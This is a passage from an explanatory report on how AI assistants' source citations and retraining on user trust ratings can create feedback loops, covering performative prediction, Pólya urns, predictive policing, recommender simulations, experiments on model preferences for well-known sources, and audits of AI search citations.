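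A penalty can restore the right order in this example. At δ = 0.4 the two outlets tie at 0.25, and with any larger penalty B scores higher. At δ = 1, for instance, A settles at 0.143 and B at 0.167. However, the scores then no longer predict the ratings, since readers would rate A at about 0.29 and B at about 0.33. The developer would also need to know roughly how much β varies to choose a large enough penalty.

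Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, studied a similar problem, in which a model uses many input features and feedback can be stronger for some than for others. They measured how well the retrained model predicted data that no model had influenced. When feedback is weak and there is plenty of data, the best penalty is proportional to the average strength of the feedback. This penalty cancels the feedback completely only if the features are uncorrelated and all have the same feedback strength. For uncorrelated features, the remaining error is approximately the variance of the feedback strengths across features. For the two outlets, whose average β is 0.4, this rule gives exactly the penalty at which A and B tie, so the developer cannot tell them apart.

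Cyffers and colleagues also tested the rule on housing and law-school data with an invented feedback effect. With 4,000 samples per round, the best penalty rose with the average feedback, as predicted, but with only 100 samples per round on the law-school data, it fell as the average feedback rose. A developer with few ratings per outlet could therefore be wrong even about whether to strengthen or weaken the penalty.

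Normalisation makes the error worse here by widening the gap between A and B. Rescaling the table after each round so that the squared scores add up to 1 takes A to about 0.88 and B to 0.48. A leads after one round even if the table starts with the correct ratio of 2 to 3. Hardt extends his normalisation theorem to some kinds of uneven feedback, but only where feedback acting on the stable signal leaves its proportions unchanged. Here the proportions change because one β is 0.6 and the other is 0.2.

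### Recovering β from successive models

A developer who keeps old versions of the table may be able to measure β directly. A's first three scores are 0, 0.20 and 0.32, so the score rises by 0.20 and then by 0.12. The ratio of the second rise to the first is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, which is A's β. This works because s is the same in both rounds, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the next, leaving the second rise equal to β times the first. If there is a penalty, the developer multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ to get β.

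Once β is known, the stable signal follows. For A it is 0.32 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.20. B's scores of 0, 0.30 and 0.36 give a β of 0.2 and a signal of 0.30. Ranking the outlets by these signals puts B first after only two retrainings, before A's score has overtaken B's. The method doesn't require the scores to converge, so it also works when β is greater than 1.

The developer has to do this separately for each outlet. Hardt's formula for a single β shared by all outlets would give 0.32 in this example, which is too low for A and too high for B.

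These calculations assume the developer knows the average ratings exactly. In a real survey, the estimate becomes less reliable as the scores approach their limits, because the rises between rounds shrink. A's score goes from 0.435 to 0.461 to 0.477 in rounds four to six. An error of 0.01 in the last number, which is normal for a yes-or-no survey of 2,500 people, could make β appear anywhere from 0.21 to 0.99. The early rounds are therefore the most informative, but a developer who starts keeping records years after launch will have missed them.

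A confidence interval for the current scores describes only the current round, so it can't replace one for the stable point that later rounds approach. In simulations, *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) found that an interval can be valid for a model trained once but not for that stable point.

The method also fails when the environment changes. Suppose A breaks a major story between the two surveys and its stable signal rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Its third score is then 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.36, and the ratio of the rises is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. The developer would conclude that β is 0.8 and that the score is converging to 1.0, when β is still 0.6 and the score is converging to 0.6. If a scandal had instead cut A's signal to 0.08, the third score would be 0.20 again, the ratio would be 0, and there would seem to be no feedback. A change in β causes the same problem, for example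 if a redesign moves citations from a side panel into the text.

Three scores are not enough to tell whether a rise came from the model or from the news. *Partially Performative Prediction* proves that even with drift, each retraining closes part of the distance to the current stable point if feedback is weak enough, though that point may then move again. How far the scores lag depends on how far and how often the stable point moves. If A's signal rose by 0.01 every round, its stable score would rise by 0.025 every round and its actual score would trail by about 0.06. The table would be fairly up to date, but the developer would have no reliable estimate of how much the model had contributed to it.

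Randomness could help to separate a model's influence on trust ratings from other causes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) examines what a developer can learn by adding random noise to a model's predictions. If noise were added to a table of source scores, some differences between outlets' scores would be unrelated to their quality or to recent events, and any matching differences in later ratings would reflect the model's influence. The paper acknowledges that a company may have good reasons not to randomise, including concern for its users. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) reported that people's own preferences can be recovered from a single snapshot of a recommender's ratings, but their method relies on assumptions about how the feedback works in place of the missing history.

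### What the result assumes

Every source has to keep receiving ratings. Hardt allows the model to change how often each source appears by any amount, as long as none disappears from the data. In the simulated lending market of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), retraining only on accepted applicants was among the worst methods tested.

The response must also be affine, meaning that each extra unit of score adds the same amount to the rating. Some experimental evidence from outside news supports this. In three laboratory experiments, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) found that the rating a recommender displayed pulled people's own ratings towards it, and that the effect was linear over the range tested. In the experiments on television programmes, viewers gave their ratings immediately after watching. The effect also depended on how reliable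 people thought the recommender was, so β for news sources might vary with people's trust in the assistant.

An affine response doesn't suit yes-or-no ratings, because it can predict that more than 100% of readers trust an outlet. Hardt handles this by applying the equation to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of yes answers to no answers, and replacing squared loss with logistic loss. The formulas then stay the same. With a β of 0.5, an outlet that 60% of readers would trust without the model ends up at 69%, and one that 40% would trust ends up at 31%.

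Because each answer has a fixed number of links, raising one outlet's score takes citations away from others. Hardt's general version allows for this by letting each outlet's rating depend on every outlet's score. If A and B both have a β of 0.6, and each unit of one outlet's score also lowers the other's rating by 0.2, signals of 0.20 and 0.30 lead to stable scores of 0.17 and 0.67. The scores keep the order of the signals, but competition changes the ratio from 2:3 to 1:4.

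If the response jumps at a cut-off, the formulas no longer apply, and the developer may have to settle for a stable mixture of tables. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) showed how to reach such a mixture with far fewer deployments than their earlier method needed. But the number of deployments still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and they proved that in the worst case no method can do much better when the mixture has to be very accurate. A table of 1,000 outlets could therefore need thousands of deployments, while they suggest that a large platform might manage a few dozen a year.

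The result also depends on how readers combine their own opinion with the model's influence. In the two-outlet example, citations add trust on top of what readers already think. Readers might instead take a weighted average:

expected rating = (1 − β) × own opinion + β × current score.

This is the same equation with s = (1 − β) × own opinion, so the stable score equals the reader's own opinion for any β. Given A's scores of 0, 0.20 and 0.32, readers' own opinion would then be 0.50 for A, and B's scores would put it at 0.375 for B. The order in the final table, with A first, would be correct, and the recovered signals of 0.20 and 0.30 would give the wrong order.

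The scores are identical in the two cases, so a developer can't use them to work out which is true. The developer could find out by asking readers who had never seen the assistant's answers to rate A. Those readers would rate it at about 0.20 if citations add trust and about 0.50 if readers average. Averaging fits the television experiments, where people saw a number and moved towards it. Averaging seems less likely for citations, because readers don't see the score, and someone who never sees a newspaper cited has no low number to average in.

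Finally, the stable signal has to be what the developer wants to learn. Hardt suggests that it might represent the quality of a video, but the equation requires only that it doesn't depend on the model, so it could equally be a prejudice that readers share. If readers mark down every outlet from a poor region by 0.1, however accurate it is, that 0.1 is part of the stable signal in every round, and with a β of 0.6, retraining enlarges it to 0.25. Fame that an incumbent earned decades before the assistant existed would persist in the same way. Both would remain in the scores even if the developer recovered β perfectly and removed all of the model's influence.

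## Theory and simulation: when an early lead becomes permanent

In Hardt's model, repeated retraining eventually erases the effect of the starting table, as long as readers keep rating every source. In other feedback models, the starting conditions have a permanent effect, and in some of these, two equally good sources end up far apart because one was ahead, or lucky, in the first few rounds.

### The Pólya urn

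The simplest of these models is the Pólya urn. An urn contains balls of two colours. At each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. For news sources, each colour is an outlet, each draw is a citation, and each added ball is a good rating from a reader who saw the citation. The assistant cites each outlet in proportion to the good ratings that outlet has collected so far.

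Take two equally good outlets, an incumbent with 3 balls and a newcomer with 1. The assistant cites the incumbent with probability 3/4, which raises the incumbent's share of the balls to 4/5. Otherwise the share falls to 3/5. The expected share after one citation is

3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4.

The same is true at every later step, so the incumbent's share, averaged over many repetitions, stays at 75%. In a single run, the share settles because each new ball is a smaller part of the total, but the value it settles at is random. From a 75% share, one draw can move the share by 15 percentage points when the urn has 4 balls, but by less than 0.02 points when it has 4,000.

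Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the distribution of the final share. It is Beta(a, b), where a and b are the starting numbers of balls. With 3 and 1, the density at a share of x is 3x², so the chance that the incumbent keeps a majority is

∫ 3x² dx from ½ to 1 = 1 − (½)³ = 0.875.

The newcomer overtakes the incumbent in 12.5% of runs. The incumbent ends up with more than 90% of the citations in about 27% of runs, even though it is no better than the newcomer.

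A longer history makes the outcome more predictable. If the outlets start with 30 and 10 balls, the standard deviation of the final share is 7 percentage points, compared with 19 for 3 and 1. Stronger feedback makes the outcome less predictable. According to *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023), adding Δ balls at each draw changes the distribution to Beta(a/Δ, b/Δ). With Δ = 3 and a start of 3 and 1 balls, the incumbent's average share is still 75%, but its chance of ending above 90% rises to 46%, and the newcomer's rises from 0.1% to 3.5%.

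Economists call this kind of random but lasting outcome "lock-in." A developer sees only one run and can't tell from it how much of the outcome was luck. For this reason, a well-known experiment on a music market ran several copies of the market side by side.

An assistant may also give the leading outlet more than its proportional share of citations, since each answer has room for only a few links. Pemantle describes an urn in which each draw takes the majority colour among three balls. If each colour represents an outlet and each draw a citation, an outlet with 75% of the balls gets 84% of the citations. In the long run one outlet's share approaches 100%, even if the two started with equal shares.

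### Sources that readers never get to rate again

An assistant that cites only its top-rated source collects no ratings of the others. This selective observation is common outside news. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of hiring software, which receives feedback only on the people an employer hired.

Suppose a new source satisfies 70% of readers, while an established source with thousands of ratings satisfies 60%. The assistant shows the new source to three readers before choosing between them. The probability that all three are dissatisfied is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. In that case, the new source's average is 0, and the assistant may never show it again. If it doesn't, further ratings can't correct the mistake because they are all ratings of the established source.

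An assistant that drops the newcomer as soon as its average falls below 60% makes this mistake far more often. It drops the newcomer if the first rating is bad, or if the first is good and the second is bad, which together have a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Later drops below 60% raise the probability that the better source permanently loses its place to about 0.69.

These errors mostly involve underrating good sources. If a poor new source gets high ratings from its first few readers, the assistant keeps citing it, and later ratings bring its average down. A good new source with low early ratings gets no later ratings unless the developer uses exploration, which means deliberately showing sources whose quality is uncertain.

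### A runaway loop in predictive policing

Ensign and colleagues studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police patrols. Officers discover crimes where they patrol, and those discoveries become new data for the software. In the simplest version of their model, one officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each neighbourhood. The colour of a ball drawn from the urn determines where the officer goes, and a new ball of that colour is added only if the officer sees a crime.

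If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, this process is a slower Pólya urn. The software's long-run estimate is random, with odds that depend on the starting records, so it may never show that the rates are equal.

If the rates differ, the urn runs away to the neighbourhood with more crime. Let x be neighbourhood A's share of the records, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of seeing a crime on a visit to A or B. A's share of new records is

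xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B),

which is below x whenever λ_A is below λ_B. A therefore tends to lose ground however small the difference is. With rates of 10% and 11%, Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of visits to B approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime.

This result concerns the very long run. In the same model, ignoring chance, if two neighbourhoods with those rates started with equal numbers of records, the total would have to grow about 17 billion-fold before A's share fell to 10%. An early lead can also last a long time without being permanent. If an incumbent starts with 300 good ratings and satisfies 60% of readers, and a newcomer starts with 100 and satisfies 70%, the newcomer catches up only when each has about 219,000 good ratings.

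Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use from earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The areas started with 609 and 379 balls, one for each past incident. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that gives less weight to old records. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%.

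Residents also report crimes in places where no officer is patrolling. Giving those reports the same weight as officers' discoveries reduced the error but did not eliminate it. In a comparison between the busiest area and a random one, the busiest area's correct share was 61%, but the paper's formula gives about 66%. This result assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, which the researchers doubt.

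Their correction discounts discoveries more heavily in places that officers visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to neighbourhood A, the software discards 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. When A's share of patrols is x, its discoveries enter the records at a rate of x × λ_A × (1 − x) and B's at (1 − x) × λ_B × x. The visit shares cancel, so the ratio of recorded discoveries matches the ratio of the true crime rates. A developer could instead keep every discovery and weight it by one over the probability of a visit.

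With this correction, the simulated urns approached the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues also applied it to the data going into PredPol, a commercial system, without changing the software. Across 300 simulated year-long runs, PredPol's uncorrected predictions varied wildly from run to run. The corrected predictions were still noisy but stayed around the true ratio.

### How far policing resembles source ratings

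The policing model applies best to an assistant that learns from counts, such as clicks or how many readers choose an outlet as a favourite. Nine times as many citations could easily produce nine times as many clicks. An average rating doesn't rise just because more people rate an outlet, so using averages avoids this particular runaway loop. A survey that asks a representative sample about every outlet also avoids selective observation, although people may have little to say about an outlet they have never seen.

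The correction has limits too. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols change how many crimes officers record, not how many occur, but a citation can change the rating itself. If familiarity raises a reader's rating from 3 to 4, giving that reader less weight leaves the rating at 4. The correction also can't help an outlet the assistant never cites, because there are no ratings to weight.

The aims also differ. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each area's share of crime, but it isn't obvious that citations should match each outlet's share of good ratings, since a reader with one question wants the best source for it. Sending nearly every reader to one outlet may serve them well if that outlet is even slightly better. The harm comes when the leading outlet is no better than the others, or when the assistant has stopped collecting the evidence that would show whether it is.

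### Simulations of recommenders

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recommenders on simulated users, starting from real Amazon purchase records and Last.fm listening records. The simulation retrained each recommender every month for two simulated years and varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

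They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a few items get nearly all of it. On the Amazon data, concentration generally rose with the adoption rate. With the SpectralCF recommender, it rose from 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. Raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. Another method, ItemKNN, sent more purchases to less popular items. On the Last.fm data, the adoption rate made little difference to concentration. The increases slowed over time, so concentration seemed to be levelling off.

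The users' independent choices followed an invented rule under which 40% of their options came from the most popular items overall, 40% from the items they had chosen most often themselves, and 20% at random from items new to them. Popular items therefore had an advantage even without a recommender.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two traditional recommenders with two generative ones. The traditional systems, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, give each product a score. The generative systems, TIGER and OneRec, generate a product's code piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. About 4,900 simulated users received recommendations for office products and 19,400 for toys and games. In each of 15 cycles, a language model simulating each user chose one of five recommended products, and the researchers then retrained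 the recommender on all the choices.

| Recommender | Type | Gini coefficient for toys and games, first to last cycle | Overlap between users' lists of office products, last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.598 to 0.907 | 0.223 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.569 to 0.760 | 0.138 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.933 to 0.970 | 0.108 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.903 to 0.916 | 0.064 |

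The overlap is the number of products two users' lists share, divided by the number on either list, averaged over all pairs of users. By this measure, the generative systems kept users' office-product lists more distinct. But for toys and games, the generative systems were already about as concentrated in the first cycle as SASRec was in the last, and concentration rose for all four systems. TIGER's recommendations also became concentrated in fewer broad groups of products, which the product lists only partly show. The ten most common opening codes, which correspond to these groups, led to 27% of its office-product recommendations at first and 87% by the end.

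Only the users' starting histories were real. Yang and colleagues didn't check the simulated choices against real behaviour, and they ran each setting once, so they warn against reading the results as estimates of what happens to real users. Each simulated user also had to choose one of the five products, so even a list of poor recommendations added a purchase to the data for the next round of training. The simulation therefore doesn't cover the case of a reader who dislikes every source in an answer.

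Both simulations cover the exposure and retraining links, but they use purchases or listening instead of trust ratings. Neither assigns items a true quality, so they can't show whether a lead is deserved.

Concentration can also arise without any feedback. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed language models random sets of 30 research papers and let them cite at most ten. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with 16% under random choice. In a longer version, the researchers added model-written papers in each round. On average, the share of the original papers shown to a model that it cited rose from 33% to about 63%. This could easily look like a feedback loop, but being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again. The original papers had become rarer in each set,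 so they had fewer strong competitors.

### What decides between forgetting and lock-in

The effect of an early lead can fade if sources keep receiving evidence even when the assistant doesn't show them. In the Pólya urn, only the colour drawn gains balls. Bernard Friedman studied an urn in which the other colour also gains some. Pemantle reports that the two colours then approach equal shares whatever the starting mix, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other.

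Reported crimes have a similar effect in the policing model, since both neighbourhoods keep adding to the records wherever the officer goes. For news sources, the equivalent is ratings from people who know an outlet from somewhere other than the assistant. But an assistant can still get the answer wrong even when the starting point no longer affects the result. With reported crimes included, the higher-crime area's share of the urn settles at the same value whatever the starting records, and that value is still too high.

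Visibility also affects citations in simulations of academic publishing. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research (2025)* had language models play authors who chose papers to cite. When the simulation recommended papers at random instead of through its search engine, the most-cited papers received fewer citations.

Even when an early lead eventually disappears, it may shrink too slowly for that to matter. In Friedman's urn, if each draw adds nine balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, halving the leader's margin above a 50% share takes 32 times as many draws. If each draw instead adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, it takes about 10^150 times as many, so the early lead is permanent on any realistic timescale.

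## Experiments on models: preference for well-known sources

A language model can give a famous newspaper an early lead by picking its article over an equally good one from an unknown outlet before any reader has rated either. Researchers looked for such preferences in four studies from 2026, where "preference" means only that a model chooses one source more often than another. In three studies, they kept the content the same and changed the name or description of its source. In the fourth, they hid the real names to see which content the models would choose. None of the studies measured readers' trust, so all four concern the citation link of the feedback loop.

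### The same story under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twelve language models were asked which of two versions of the same news story they would publish. Each version was labelled with a different outlet. The models came from six developers and included GPT-4.1 Mini and several small open models. The researchers paired every outlet with every other and controlled for the order of the two stories. An outlet's score was the percentage of its comparisons in which the model chose it, so a model with no preference would give every outlet about 50%.

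The scores for a list of outlets from the political left, right and centre had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 21 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, but only 8 with the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to have similar rankings.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two outlets had higher journalistic standards, without showing a story. GPT-4.1 Mini's standard deviation then rose to 29 points, about what a model would get by ranking every outlet in one strict order. Some models' direct rankings also differed a lot from the rankings implied by their story choices, so asking a model which outlets it trusts does not reliably predict which ones it will cite.

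Preferences also depended on the subject. When the models chose papers for a university seminar, they picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about medicine, but only 19% of the time if they were about computer vision. This is sensible, because a journal's name is some evidence of its expertise. The effect of context was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

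In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably, and they picked right-leaning articles more often when those carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

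The researchers counted how often each outlet's name appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared in many of these documents but the models ranked it low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high. Counting one phrase is a narrow test, and the models' training data are not public, but the result suggests that an established outlet benefits from its reputation and not just from how often people mention it.

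Later training can change a model's preferences. Two of the twelve models came from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. On the political list, the standard deviation was 19 points for the version Meta trained to follow instructions and 4 points for the version DeepSeek trained on the output of its own reasoning model. Retraining on trust ratings might therefore change preferences too, although the study didn't test this.

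### When two sources disagree

Real outlets differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which part of a reputation matters. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented sources instead. The researchers gave 13 open models two tables about the same fictional person, place or product. The tables disagreed on a single fact, such as a date of birth, and came from different sources, such as a civil registry and a social media user. The models had to choose between the two answers for 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders.

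The experiments measured how much adding sources changed the probability a model gave to an answer. For example, a model might give an answer a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the alternative. Its preference for the agency would then be 10 percentage points.

Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to side with newspapers that had a higher stated circulation and with social media users who had more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, the preference for higher-circulation newspapers disappeared, so the models were not just reacting to a large number.

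A small new outlet could therefore be at a disadvantage even against a larger one that is absent from the model's training data, if the model's input includes their audience figures. But follower counts had less consistent effects in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where some models preferred outlets with fewer followers. The difference may be due to the size of the gaps in follower counts, since Schuster and colleagues compared users with fewer than 100 followers to users with at least 1,000.

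Repetition had a much larger effect than the type of source. In one test, a government agency contradicted a social media user. Adding a second user who repeated the first user's table moved the models' answers towards the users' claim by 33.9 points on average. Showing the same user's table twice moved them by almost as much, 30.0 points. In both cases, every model ended up preferring the social media claim. But when the researchers listed both users above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points. The shift therefore depended mostly on repeated text and very little on the number of users making the claim.

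This could matter for news because many websites publish the same agency report, and a search may return several copies. A model might then accept the repeated claim over a contradictory one from a better source. However, the experiment measured which answers the models chose, not which sources they cited. It also used tables and multiple-choice questions, and the models answered without reasoning step by step.

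Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with and without repetition, and added an instruction to consider credibility. When government sources were set against social media, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 and raised the model's preference for government from 3.4 points to 9.1. The training examples included neither type of source, so the model had learned something more general than a rule about particular sources.

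### A real brand against an invented one

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, tested newer models on product pages. They also audited live answers, but an audit can't show whether a model chose a brand for its name or for its page's content. In the experiment, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek V3.2 each answered 24 shopping questions and ranked five product pages without searching the web. The researchers changed the names on one page and left the other four unchanged. They also varied the order of the pages and collected 38,400 rankings in the main experiment.

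With its real names, the page had an average rank of 3.21, where 1 is best. With an invented brand and product, it fell to 3.65. The loss of 0.44 positions has a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.69, and it occurred with all four models and in all four product sectors. The other versions show where it came from:

| Names on the page | Average positions lost |
|---|---|
| Real brand, real product | 0 |
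| Real brand, invented product | 0.14 |
| Better-known rival brand, invented product | 0.20 |
| Less-known rival brand, invented product | 0.25 |
| Invented brand, invented product | 0.44 |

The difference between the two rivals was not statistically significant, even though the better-known one was at least four times as popular. Replacing the less-known rival with an invented brand lowered the ranking by a further 0.19 positions, which was significant. Whether the model recognised a brand mattered more than how famous the brand was. If news sources work the same way, a newcomer's disadvantage could shrink a lot once models recognise its name. But models had already mentioned the less-known rivals in answers to the same questions, so the experiment doesn't cover real companies too obscure to be mentioned.

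Better writing didn't make up for an unknown name. Without changing any facts, the researchers rewrote the page to put the key information first, read more fluently, or sound more authoritative. On average, the rewrites improved its rank by 0.02 positions, and the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than 0.05. New or better facts might still have helped.

### Preferences for content when the names are fake

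Models might give most of their citations to a few sources even if names had no effect. Alemohammad and colleagues tested this by having models write short reviews or opinion pieces that cited at most ten of 30 papers, chosen randomly from a pool of 120. The papers were real and concerned knowledge distillation, a method of training a small model to imitate a larger one. The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors and random years, and without journal names or citation counts. Each model wrote 120 pieces, and each paper was offered about 30 times.

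Across the eleven models, the top tenth of the papers received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. If a model had treated all the papers alike, any particular paper would have had about a 3 in 100,000 chance of going uncited.

The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work, such as a paper on detecting objects in 3D. They may have recognised some abstracts and remembered that those papers were highly cited, so the researchers had other models rewrite all the titles and abstracts. GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed. They had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the original ones for the four sets of rewrites that changed the wording while best preserving the meaning. The researchers also moved each abstract to a different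 record, with a different invented author and year, and GPT-5 mini's preferences followed the abstracts almost entirely.

Even the invented names had a small effect. Content accounted for about 89% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, and the invented authors and years for about 5%. Most of that 5% came from the surnames, although they contained no information about the papers.

A model could still recognise a paper by its ideas after a rewrite, and one result is consistent with this. In the longer version of the experiment, models agreed much less about model-written papers (a correlation of 0.20) than about real ones (0.68). Part of their agreement about the real papers may therefore come from what they learned about those papers during training. But the model-written papers may also have differed less from one another in the ways that affect the models' choices.

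### Agreement between vendors

Models from different companies preferred many of the same papers. The average correlation between two models' preferences, corrected for random noise, was 0.71. It was between 0.77 and 0.83 for models from the same company and between 0.63 and 0.70 for models from different companies. In 2.5% of the cases where a paper appeared in a task, all eleven models cited it. If they had chosen independently, this would have happened about once in 200,000 cases.

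Using several vendors' models would therefore spread citations less than a developer might hope. Alemohammad and colleagues measured how much more two reference lists overlapped than random lists would. Dividing the tasks equally among all eleven models removed only 28% of this excess overlap. The best mixture removed about 45%, largely by dropping the eight models that concentrated their citations most, while the single best model alone removed about 40%.

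If the same is true of news, feedback would also be harder to measure. A developer might compare its users' trust ratings with those of people who have never used its assistant. But if those people use a competitor's assistant that favours the same outlets, their ratings could rise too, and the comparison would underestimate the effect of citations on trust.

### The comparison with experts

To check whether the models had simply made good choices that any knowledgeable reader would make, Alemohammad and colleagues asked eight experts to choose from the same sets of papers under the same limit. The experts completed 53 of the 120 tasks. The experts' most-cited tenth of papers received 18.9% of the citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected from random choice on those tasks. The models' figures for the same tasks were between 24.5% and 31.9%.

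The experts had only selected papers, while the models had also written about them, so the researchers reran the models and asked only for a list of citations. The top tenth still received between 22.9% and 34.5%.

The comparison is weaker than the number of experts suggests, because one person completed 41 of the 53 tasks. The result was similar without that person's tasks, but only 12 remained. The researchers estimate that the experts could have had an undetected shared preference up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's. All the papers were on one topic, and each had between 50 and 500 citations when collected, so the set contained no famous paper that every expert would feel obliged to cite.

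The experts' choices also don't show which papers deserved to be cited. Their selections overlapped with the models' no more than expected by chance, and the experts showed little consistent preference. This is evidence that the models share a preference that experts don't, but not that choosing papers at random would serve readers better.

### Two biases and their remedies

A source can therefore lose citations because of its name or because of its content. To separate the two, a developer can swap names and articles between outlets. Suppose a model compares articles by a small weekly, the Harbour Gazette, and a national newspaper with other pages on the same subject, and the developer records how often it cites each version. These figures are invented:

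| | Gazette's name | National newspaper's name |
|---|---|---|
| Gazette's article | 20% | 35% |
| National newspaper's article | 30% | 45% |

The national newspaper leads by 25 points in ordinary use, 45% to 20%. Its name accounts for 15 of these points and its article for the other 10, so hiding the names would reduce the lead to 10 points.

Telling a model to ignore source names doesn't seem to work. When Khan and colleagues told their models not to be swayed by preconceptions about news sources, the instruction made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. A developer could instead remove the names before the model chooses sources and restore them when displaying the links. This wouldn't always hide the source, though. When Monaco and colleagues replaced every name on a product page, the models still guessed the brand correctly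 38% of the time. Removing names would also discard useful information, since a medical journal's name is a good reason to prefer it on a medical question.

Hiding names can't remove the models' preference for certain content, because they showed it even though Alemohammad and colleagues had hidden the names. Allowing more citations might help. In early trials without a limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from random. But an assistant that shows only a few links would have to change how it selects pages, for example by sometimes choosing at random among those of similar quality. Models from different vendors share so many preferences that this change might expose readers to more new sources than switching vendors would.

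A developer needs to know whether a content preference is a mistake before correcting it. Models should favour pages that answer the question well, and the national newspaper's 10-point advantage might reflect better reporting. A name preference is easier to identify as an error when the articles are equally accurate, because the name then adds nothing useful for the reader.

Both biases would remain even if the developer removed all feedback from its trust ratings. With perfectly accurate source scores, the ranking component might put the Gazette's article first, but the language model could still cite the national newspaper because of its bias toward well-known names.

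## Audits of deployed systems: which sources get cited

In a live product, a model's citations reflect its preference for well-known names, but the search index, the ranking of pages and agreements with publishers can also affect them. Audits of these products show the combined effect.

### News citations in 2025

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a platform where people put a question to two AI search models and choose the better answer. The conversations took place between March and May 2025 and involved twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of which went to news outlets. News made up about 19% of citations for OpenAI's models and about 8% for the others.

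| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News citations | 7,643 | 5,396 | 19,826 |
| Number of outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share of the most-cited outlet | 22.8% (Reuters) | 4.3% (indiatimes.com) | 3.2% (BBC) |
| Share of the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press, received 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's agreements with publishers could explain part of this, but Yang could not test this explanation.

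Models from the same company cited much more similar outlets than models from different companies did. Yang compared them with a similarity score that is 1 if two models divide their citations among outlets in the same proportions and 0 if they have no outlet in common. Scores were between 0.82 and 0.99 within a company and between 0.11 and 0.58 across companies. In the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, models from different companies chose from the same papers, and their choices were much more similar. Much of the difference between live products may therefore come from search, since each company's search gives its models different pages to choose from.

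### Why the Gini index gives a different order

By the share of the top 20 outlets, Google's models are more concentrated than Perplexity's, but by the Gini index they are less so. If a company's models cite U outlets, with x₁, x₂ and so on citations each and an average of x̄, the index is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of outlets i and j) / (2U²x̄).

The sum includes each pair of outlets in both orders, so the index is the average difference in citations between two outlets picked at random, divided by twice the average number of citations per outlet.

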